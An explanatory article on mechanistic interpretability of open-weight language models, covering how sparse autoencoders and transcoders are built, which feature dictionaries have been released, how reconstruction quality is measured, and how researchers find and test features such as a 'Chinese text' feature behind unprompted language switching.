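# Linking internal features to model behaviour with open interpretability tools

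## What it means to link an internal feature to behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Much of it now concerns open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, so people outside the company that trained a model can record and change the numbers it computes. Since 2023, several groups have published tools that break this internal activity into tens of thousands of separate features, and researchers can measure how strong each feature is for any piece of text. People then label the features, for example as "idioms" or "Chinese text". If a chatbot slips into Chinese halfway through an English answer while a feature labelled "Chinese text" is strong, the feature may have caused the slip, but getting from the label to that conclusion takes several steps, any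 of which can fail.

### From tokens to behaviour

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It defines a probability distribution over strings of text. To generate a response, a program repeatedly runs the model to predict the next token until a special end token comes up, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers.

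The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 36 layers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a technical report by Alibaba's Qwen Team. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Attention at the second "Aunt" finds the first and retrieves "Sally". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. The entries in the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

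Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a recursion. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for what attention and the MLP add at layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

so that

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

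where h(0) is the embedding. The vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position is an activation. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can work out what one component contributed to it. The researcher can also add or subtract a vector at one point and let the rest of the computation run on from there, which is the basis of nearly every experiment with features.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities predict only one token, while a behaviour is something a person sees over a whole response, such as a refusal, an invented date or a lapse into Chinese. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a small shift in probability at one position can change everything after it. Behaviours are therefore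 usually measured as rates. The Qwen Team, for example, counts the share of prompts whose response contains any Chinese when it should contain none. For Qwen3-8B after ordinary fine-tuning, the share was below 1 per cent. Linking a feature to such a rate is harder than linking it to a token. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a model's computation explain one specific token, and that it remains difficult to summarise the computation behind many tokens in a row.

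### Why researchers look for directions

Some neurons respond to a single concept, meaning a property that a person can name. Many respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron affect the behaviour associated with each concept.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features represented by these directions interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays low if only a few are present at once. This seems plausible for language. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the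 example of a model that uses the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs for a recipe, but rarely uses both together. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts.

The evidence for superposition is mixed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks store features this way, but cautioned that it was unclear how far the result applied to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. For example, if a network's feature directions are all at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several features even without superposition. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. It is also now disputed whether neurons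 are too hard to interpret in the first place. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons can account for a behaviour with as few units as learned features can.

For the residual stream, though, the case for directions does not depend on superposition. If you rotated every vector in it and adjusted the weights to match, the network would compute the same thing. No coordinate has a special status, so there is little reason to expect one coordinate to stand for one concept.

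To find candidate directions, researchers train a dictionary, an auxiliary model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Each entry is a feature, with a direction and an activation strength. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is strong and labels the feature.

The feature is part of a trained auxiliary model, the concept is an idea in someone's head, and the label is a guess that the feature matches the concept. (Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects it, which a dictionary entry may or may not do.) The match need not be one to one. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports pairs of French features where removing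 both damaged the model's French more than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

Several open-weight models have features labelled "Chinese text" or something similar. This section covers when such a feature is active, what changes if someone edits it, and whether the model normally uses it to produce Chinese.

### When is the feature active?

Deng and colleagues ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The translations share their meaning, so they differ mostly in language. For each feature, they took its average strength on one language and subtracted its average over the other nine. Feature 13788 at layer 10 stood out because it was high on Chinese and low on the other languages.

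Activity on Chinese text is, by itself, almost no evidence that a feature has anything to do with Chinese, so the contrast with other languages matters a great deal. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looked at features that were active on every sample of a given language in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Nearly all of these were also active on strings of random tokens. Many respond to punctuation, whitespace and the like, and filtering typically left fewer than five features per language.

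A feature that passes the contrast can still have a misleading label. Deng and colleagues put French and Korean nouns after a few words of Spanish, and the model's Spanish feature became more active on those nouns, so these features respond to the surrounding context as well as the word itself. They may also depend on script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that Hindi in its own script and the same Hindi in Latin letters activate largely separate sets of features. A "Chinese text" feature might likewise respond to Chinese characters but not to Chinese written in pinyin. Comparing ten languages in their ordinary spelling cannot show whether a feature responds to the language or to its script.

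### What changes if someone edits it?

The Qwen Team describes one case in which a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by strength on the faulty response and found feature 6159, a Chinese-language feature. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered wholly in English. In a more systematic test, Deng and colleagues removed the top two features of a language from the residual stream and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss rose far more for that language than for the others.

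These edits worked, but editing an active feature does not always work. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had a model complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the 23rd on the list raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The same could happen with Chinese. A feature that is strongly active whenever the prompt contains Chinese might help the model process a Chinese quotation in an English question without affecting the language of the answer.

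A feature can also affect the output strongly while matching its input poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features in Gemma 2 separately on these two properties. Features with a high output score and a low input score were better for steering than those with a low output score and a high input score. Someone who picks features only by reading the texts that activate them will therefore miss some of the most effective ones. The effect of editing a given feature can also change with the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work that found this variation, and in some cases steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

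### Does the model ordinarily use it?

If the edit makes the Chinese disappear, we know that the network responds to a change at that point. But the experimenter chose the edited state, so the result doesn't establish whether the network's own computation normally runs through that point.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a toy network in which patching a direction changes the output, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction to compute it. The network has three hidden units. Unit A copies the input, but nothing downstream reads it. Unit B connects to the output but is zero on every input. Only unit C carries the input to the output. Patching the direction that points equally along A and B means replacing one run's component along that direction with the component from a run on a different input. If the input is 0 in the first run and 1 in the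 second, A differs by 1 between them and B doesn't differ, so the patch adds one half to each. If B's output weight is 2 and C's is 1, the output moves from 0 to 1. Patching C would have the same effect.

That direction varies with the input, and editing it changes the output as predicted. It therefore passes both earlier tests, even though the unedited network never uses it.

This can happen in real language models too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from the same research, in which a model has to pick the right name to complete a sentence. Patching one direction in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole MLP scored −8 per cent on the same measure. Other researchers replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence besides the success of the edit.

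It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a model doesn't use a feature because removing it has no effect. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a model with redundant pathways can lose a feature it uses and behave as before. Something similar may happen with English. When Wong and colleagues removed the English features they had found in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on English text hardly changed at most layers, although the model can write English. They suggest that information about English is spread over so many features that deleting two makes no difference.

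The best evidence on ordinary use in the Chinese case comes from responses in which the model switched to Chinese unprompted. The Qwen Team tracked the Chinese feature's value over the tokens before the first Chinese token. In all five models tested, the value rose gradually and peaked at the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction at the token just before the switch made switching less frequent, and larger subtractions reduced it further. Subtracting the direction of an unrelated language had almost no effect.

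This is much stronger evidence than a label plus one successful edit, because it shows the feature's activation rising at the right moment in naturally occurring failures. It isn't proof, because the rise could be a by-product of whatever else was pushing the model towards Chinese. The subtraction was also done at the final layer, where removing a Chinese direction would probably make Chinese tokens less likely whatever had made them likely. A stricter test would set the feature to the value it has in similar responses that stay in English, and would check for other routes to the same output.

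How much evidence someone needs depends on their purpose. An engineer who only wants a model to stop switching to Chinese needs an edit that works and does no damage elsewhere. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of its mechanism is wrong. Someone who claims to know why the model switched languages needs stronger evidence.

### How the tools became public

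Sparse dictionaries are an old idea in signal processing and neuroscience, and researchers had tried them on a transformer language model by 2021. The current line of work took off in 2023, when several groups trained sparse autoencoders, a kind of dictionary, on the activations of very small language models. In 2024 Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model with closed weights. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) is a later copy of that work. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, with more than 400 dictionaries and over 30 million features (many of them probably overlapping) for two sizes of Gemma 2. Another group published Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B the same year. Enthusiasm then dipped. According to a history for lay readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and a feature once labelled "God"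 might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Releases still continued in 2026 with Qwen-Scope, which covers seven models, and a separate set for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

Outsiders can read about a closed model's features, but they cannot delete one and see what happens. With public weights and dictionaries, they can repeat an experiment or run one that the original researchers left out. For example, Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both experimented on language features in Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries, though neither group had trained the model or the dictionaries. They selected features by different methods, and both found that removing a language's features mainly harmed the model's performance in that language. But because both groups used the same dictionaries,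 their agreement does not show whether a different dictionary for the same model would have yielded the same features.

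## How released feature dictionaries are built and which models they cover

Two dictionaries for the same model can differ a good deal because whoever trains one decides which activations it reads, how many features it has, how many of them can be active on one token, and what text to run through the model. Each decision affects which features users can find.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most released dictionaries are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE reads an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and tries to reproduce the same vector from a few features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write this as an encoder followed by a decoder:

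f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying a feature's row by x and adding the feature's bias gives its score. The function σ then sets most scores to zero, which leaves f(x), the list of activation strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to a constant vector b_dec. The number of features is much larger than n. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* has about 65,000 features per layer, 16 times n, with 50 or 100 active on each token.

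The SAEs of 2023 used a ReLU for σ, which replaces negative scores with zero. Recent releases use stricter rules. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ, which it learns during training:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Top-k keeps the k highest feature scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so every token has the same number of active features. BatchTopK instead ranks scores across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active features than another. A single threshold for all features can replace the ranking after training, according to the forum post *BatchTopK*. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the method reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than Top-k did, and about as well as JumpReLU.

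Here is a small example. Take the activation x = (3.0, 4.1) and three features with decoder directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder be the decoder transposed, so that each score is the dot product of x with the feature's direction. Set the biases to zero and every threshold to 4.5. The scores are:

- A: 3.0
- B: 4.1
- C: 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.08

Only C passes the threshold. The reconstruction is 5.08 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.048, 4.064), which leaves a reconstruction error of

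x − x̂ = (−0.048, 0.036).

A and B together could have reproduced x exactly, as 3.0 A + 4.1 B. Whether training prefers that description depends on the loss function, which adds the squared error to a penalty on the number of active features:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

‖f(x)‖₀ counts the non-zero strengths, and its average over tokens is the dictionary's L0. Using C alone gives a squared error of 0.0036 and so a loss of 0.0036 + λ, while using A and B gives a loss of 2λ. Training therefore favours C whenever λ is above 0.0036. If A stands for "red" and B for "triangle", the dictionary then has a "red triangle" feature, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 conference paper, lists this as a known problem called feature composition.

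The early SAEs penalised the sum of the feature strengths instead of the number of active features, which made the strengths too low. In the example, the squared error with C at strength f is (f − 5.08)² + 0.0036. Adding λf moves the minimum from 5.08 down to 5.08 − λ/2. Penalising the number of active features avoids this because the penalty doesn't depend on how strong each one is. But that number changes in jumps, so its gradient with respect to the thresholds is zero almost everywhere, and training has to use an approximate gradient.

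The example also shows why the encoder shouldn't stay equal to the decoder transposed. If every threshold were 4.0, both B and C would fire, and the reconstruction would be (3.048, 8.164). The second number is about twice what it should be because B and C both account for the same part of x. McDougall and colleagues initialize the encoder to the decoder transposed, then let the two diverge during training.

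They also changed the penalty. To reach a chosen sparsity L*, they replaced the simple count with

λ · (2/L*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²,

which penalises too few active features as well as too many. A second penalty applies to features that are active very often, and with a strong version of it no feature was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Very frequent features tend to be slightly harder to interpret. Dead features, which are never active, are a problem at the other extreme. The Qwen Team added an auxiliary loss to reduce them and reports that almost all its released SAEs have a negligible number.

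### Feature absorption and Matryoshka training

The sparsity penalty can also leave gaps in a feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on every token starting with E except "Elephant". This could happen if the model represents "starts with E" by a direction e and "elephant" by a direction p, so that its activation on "Elephant" is e + p. A dictionary with separate features for e and p needs both to reconstruct that activation, while one with features for e and e + p can reconstruct it equally well using only the combined feature. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, where the "starts with E" feature is inactive on "Elephant" although the model still represents the first letter.

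Researchers call this feature absorption. It is another reason deleting a feature can have no effect. On "Elephant", for example, a different feature represents the first letter.

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow. Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, tries to reduce it by training several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the smallest dictionary might consist of the first 2,048 features, the next of the first 16,384, and the largest of all 65,536. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how each one has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. In a simple form, the loss is

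L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + sparsity penalty,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. If e belongs to the smallest dictionary and e + p doesn't, silencing e on "Elephant" causes a large error in the smallest dictionary. Training therefore keeps e active, and the elephant feature only has to add p.

Matryoshka training worked fairly well on Gemma 2 2B. The forum post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* reports far less absorption than in ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. The reconstructions were worse, but inserting them into the model raised its prediction loss by about as much as inserting the BatchTopK reconstructions did. One side effect is hedging, in which a dictionary too small to hold two correlated concepts mixes part of one into the feature for the other. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* reports that hedging and absorption push the encoder in opposite directions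 in toy models, so correcting for one can worsen the other. McDougall and colleagues used a version of Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, but they still list as an open question whether it resolves feature splitting, where a broad feature in a small dictionary breaks into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

### Transcoders and dictionaries that span layers

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one place in the model, but not how a layer turned one activation into the next. To capture this step, researchers have developed other dictionaries, which differ in their inputs and in what they reconstruct.

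| Dictionary | Reads | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation at one site | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one layer's MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The MLP inputs of all layers | The MLP outputs of all layers |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or several models | The same activations |

A transcoder has the same formulas as an SAE, but its target is the MLP's output y rather than its input x, so the squared error is ‖y − ŷ‖². This makes effects between features easy to calculate. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is linear, so doubling the earlier feature's strength doubles its direct contribution to the later feature's score.

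Part of what an MLP does is itself roughly linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to spend features on reproducing that part. A skip transcoder handles it with an extra matrix that runs straight from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections gave better reconstructions at the same L0. But the matrix W_skip has no features to label, so whatever passes through it remains unexplained in terms of concepts.

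Dictionaries that cover one layer at a time can miss a feature that the model spreads over several. A cross-layer transcoder covers all the layers, but it needs decoder weights for every pair of layers, so its parameter count grows with the square of the model's depth. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger models it includes crosscoders on four layers, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the model's depth. Each crosscoder feature reads from one of these layers and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it can't use later activations to encode earlier ones. To save computation, McDougall and colleagues built the multi-layer dictionaries from features of the single-layer ones, skipping features in later layers that closely matched one already chosen.

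### What the main releases contain

Training a full set of feature dictionaries takes so much computation and storage that most outside researchers work with released sets. Google DeepMind estimates that the original Gemma Scope used over 20 per cent of the computation needed to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. A stated aim of *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) was to reduce redundant training. The first Gemma Scope is now mainly of historical interest, since Google DeepMind announced a successor for Gemma 3 on 19 December 2025.

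The table below compares five sets. "Base" means the model after its initial training on general text, and "chat" means the version after further training to follow instructions. Width is the number of features. Documents round widths differently, so 64K and 65K both mean 65,536, and 256K and 262K both mean 262,144.

| Release | Models | Sites and layers | Width | Rule and L0 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
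| Gemma Scope, 2024 (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B base; a few layers of 27B base and 9B chat | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs at every layer of 2B and 9B; transcoders for 2B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU, several L0 values each | 4 to 16 billion tokens like those used to train Gemma 1 |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | The same three sites and transcoders at every layer; crosscoders on four layers; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | 16K and 256K at every layer; up to 1M on four layers | JumpReLU; targets of 10 and 100 at every layer, 10, 50 and 150 on four | Text like that used to train Gemma 3; chats for the chat versions |
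| Llama Scope, 2024 (He and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B base | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, and transcoders, at every layer | 32K and 128K | Modified Top-k | SlimPajama |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 (*Qwen-Scope*) | Three Qwen3 and four Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B; all base except Qwen3.5-27B | Residual stream at every layer | 32K to 128K | Top-k, 50 or 100 | Alibaba's own pretraining data |
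| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, June 2026 (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs at every layer of 1.7B and 4B; residual stream at layers 0 to 8 of 8B | 16K and 65K | JumpReLU, 80 or 160 | 5 to 9 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu |

Qwen-Scope covers the largest range of recent models, in 14 groups of SAEs, but the SAEs cover only the residual stream. Researchers can see that a feature is active after a layer, but not whether attention or the MLP put it there. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. For these, the narrow SAEs have 50 active features per token (k = 50) and the wide ones have 100. If a wide SAE gives a better result than a narrow one, researchers can't tell from comparing the two whether the cause is its width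 or its larger number of active features.

The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs were trained on activations from chat models, but the text that produced those activations came from educational web pages rather than conversations. That text is public, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the training. According to the paper, the weights will be released only "in the coming months", so outsiders can't test the features until the weights are available.

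The choice of training text matters particularly for language features. When Google DeepMind tested Gemma Scope on different kinds of text, Gemma Scope did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. The team suspects this is because Gemma Scope's training text was mostly English. A missing or poor feature for some language might therefore be due to the dictionary rather than the model.

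Researchers who compare releases must also check what a site or layer number refers to. Gemma Scope reads attention before the attention component's last linear step, while the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs read it after that step. Layer numbers start at 0 in Gemma Scope and at 1 in Qwen-Scope's overview.

### Newer and smaller sets

Dictionaries for newer models mostly come from individual researchers and tend to cover a few layers at one site. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where anyone can browse features and steer models with them, lists sets for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss-20b, among others. It also hosts neurons and other kinds of vectors, so a model can appear there without having an SAE.

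Chanin (2026), in *Gemma 4 SAEs*, provides a Matryoshka SAE with 131K features at layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* (2026) lists another SAE from the same release, with 65K features at layer 17 of the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs* cover layers 4, 16 and 28 of the 7B base model in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family, with k = 100. For the 32B base model, Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1125-32B* (2026) lists an SAE that Bartosz Cywinski trained at layer 32, with 131K features. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) lists BatchTopK SAEs by Andy Arditi for the residual stream of OpenAI's open-weight model. The largest Llama model on Neuronpedia's list is Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire released its SAE, along with one for Llama 3.1 8B, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

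Some of these sets had very little training. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by dams2005, provides SAEs for four layers of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The SAEs have up to 163,840 features but were trained on only about 20 million activations per layer, whereas Google DeepMind used at least 4 billion tokens for each SAE in Gemma Scope. The four recommended dictionaries had a normalised squared error between 0.27 and 0.33, and none of the features has a label. They may still be useful for exploring a model that has few other SAEs, but a feature's absence from them is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

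### How researchers measure reconstruction quality

There are two standard measures. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the dictionary's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always guessing the mean activation. Some papers report the variance explained, which is 1 − FVU.

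The other measure is the rise in language-model loss. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation x with x̂ at one site, and record how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. This captures effects that FVU misses, because a small error can matter a great deal if it lies in a direction that later layers use.

The two measures can give different results. In the original Gemma Scope, FVU was similar across sites, but residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more than attention or MLP SAEs did. Google DeepMind suggests this is because one layer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it changes the stream only slightly, whereas an error in the stream itself affects everything later. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions of attention outputs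 damaged the model's performance most. The models differ, and the SAEs read attention at different points, so I would not assume either pattern holds for another model. A wider dictionary is also not always better. In the same Qwen model, attention SAEs with 65K features were less stable than those with 16K at the same L0.

FVU can also depend on very few tokens. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, atawfeek tested Decode Research's SAEs for a small Gemma 4 base model on about 262,000 tokens. At layer 7 they explained only 19 per cent of the variance, but 0.1 per cent of the tokens accounted for 88 per cent of the squared error. Without those tokens, the variance explained was 90 per cent. The tokens did not have unusually large activations, so the common practice of filtering by activation size would not have removed them. An earlier test on seven short texts had not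 revealed the problem. Releases differ in which tokens they exclude, which makes their published scores hard to compare.

Trainers can aim for the second measure directly. After ordinary training, McDougall and colleagues briefly trained a few of their dictionaries on a combined loss,

(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β),

where MSE is the reconstruction loss and KL measures how far the model's predictions with the reconstruction differ from its original ones. The factor α keeps the two terms at a similar scale, and β sets how much weight the predictions get. The purpose is to learn features that matter for what the model predicts.

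The two measures leave out much of what someone studying a behaviour needs to know. The rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so a missing feature for a rare behaviour could have almost no effect on it. Neither measure tests whether a feature matches a concept. To test this, McDougall and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from example texts, then checked whether a model could use the description to pick out other texts on which the feature was active. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that dictionaries with similar functional behaviour need not contain the same features. Both Gemma Scope reports say there is no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

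The reconstruction error also affects experiments. Any activation equals its reconstruction plus the error. If a researcher replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, the error is lost along with any information it contained, and this loss alone may change the output. Adding only the change to the original activation keeps the error. In the toy example, removing C this way leaves (−0.048, 0.036) rather than zero.

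### Do base-model dictionaries work on chat models?

Most behaviours that people want to explain, such as refusals, occur in chat models, yet many dictionaries come from base models. Google DeepMind tested whether this matters for Gemma 2 9B. The team generated 1,024 responses with the chat model and reconstructed its activations using SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but their FVU was noticeably worse. The team hypothesises that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, a base dictionary could do well on the loss while missing the features that distinguish a chat model.

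*DLM-Scope* (2026) found a similar result in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which produces text by repeatedly refining it rather than writing one token at a time. SAEs trained on the base model transferred to the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested. At the deepest layer, they raised the loss more than SAEs trained on the tuned model did.

Gemma 4 seems to be a clear exception. When atawfeek applied the base SAEs to the chat version of the small Gemma 4 model, the variance explained on general text was −1008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. At layer 7, the squared error was therefore about 1,009 times that of the constant guess. Excluding outlying tokens made no difference. Further training on about 25 million tokens of chat-model activations raised the variance explained to between 0.81 and 0.87, whereas the base SAEs had needed a billion tokens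 of training. This is one developer's result from a single run per layer, and atawfeek did not measure the effect on the model's loss. But the failure is so large that anyone using a base dictionary on a chat model should check the reconstruction first, which takes little time.

McDougall and colleagues adapted every base-model dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 to the corresponding chat model. They had the chat model answer user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then continued training the base-model dictionary on activations from these conversations. Starting from the base dictionary instead of random values speeds up training and lets researchers compare the two versions feature by feature. The training data is also closer to how people use the models than that of the 2024 chat SAEs, which used ordinary documents with chat markers placed around them.

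Qwen-Scope doesn't provide dictionaries for both the base and chat versions of any model. Of the seven models it covers, only Qwen3.5-27B has dictionaries trained on the chat version. The dictionaries for the other six were trained on base versions, so anyone using them on a chat model is relying on them to transfer.

### Which dictionary to use

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four selected layers, with 262K features and a medium L0 of 30 to 60, for steering or finding features related to a behaviour. The model card for the 4B chat version, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, recommends widths of 64K or 256K. The two documents give different ranges for a "large" L0 (90 to 150 in the announcement and 60 to 150 on the card), so it is safer to read the exact value in each SAE's configuration file.

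The announcement recommends the transcoders with skip connections for tracing how features lead to one prediction, because they cover every layer. It suggests using 16K features rather than 262K when compute is limited, since tracing large models takes a lot of it. Cross-layer transcoders may give simpler graphs. On one prompt in the 1B chat model, McDougall and colleagues needed fewer cross-layer transcoder features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the total influence. Researchers who want a cross-layer transcoder for the 4B model or anything larger would have to train it themselves.

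## Finding features associated with a behaviour

A search for features usually starts with a prompt on which the model does something of interest. SAELens is an open-source Python library for training and running SAEs, and SAELens' *Usage Guide* has a simple example, which finds the features of Gemma 2 2B that are most active on "The capital of France is". It has five steps:

1. Load the model and an SAE. The guide uses a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, for the residual stream after layer 12.
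2. Run the prompt through the model and record the residual stream at that layer, which gives 2,304 numbers per token.
3. Encode each of these vectors with the SAE, which gives 16,384 activation strengths per token, nearly all of them zero.
4. Rank the features by their strength on the last token, where the model predicts the next word, and keep the top ten.
5. Read the texts on which each of the ten is strongest.

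### Software for recording activations

SAELens handles the SAE, but other libraries can record activations. TransformerLens gives each point in a network a standard name, so much the same code works on a Llama model and a Gemma model. Early versions rebuilt every model inside the library, and support for new models lagged. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a version that adds the standard names to the original code from Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models are published. This version supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

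The change matters for anyone who copies code from an older tutorial. By default, the old loader rescaled and centred some of the model's weights, which was meant to preserve the predictions but changed the activations. Most SAEs were trained on unprocessed activations, so SAELens advises users of the old loader to turn the processing off. If they leave it on, the vectors still have the right length, so the code runs without an error message but returns the wrong features. The new loader doesn't process the weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour. With either loader, one more line of code can decode the features and check that the reconstruction is close to the original activation.

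Some models are too large to run on a researcher's own computer. The nnsight library can read and edit activations in any model built with PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, and can send the same experiment to a remote service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes how this lets users share both GPUs and loaded models. Encoding needs only the recorded activations, so a researcher can download those from NDIF and run the SAE on a much smaller machine.

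### Looking features up on Neuronpedia

The ranking produces ten feature numbers, which mean nothing by themselves. Neuronpedia has a page for each feature in the dictionaries it hosts. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, each page has a label, the texts on which the feature is strongest, the output tokens it raises and lowers most, and a box where visitors can test whether the feature responds to their own text. Programs can fetch the same data through a public interface, and Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers bulk downloads for some SAEs.

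The site also lets visitors do the earlier steps without code, by searching the labels or entering a text to see which features are strongest on it. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a search that shows the strongest features for each token separately, although it covers only one dictionary at a time. Its two filters are worth copying in any search. One hides features that are active very often, and the other hides the marker at the start of a text, where strengths can be so high that they obscure everything else.

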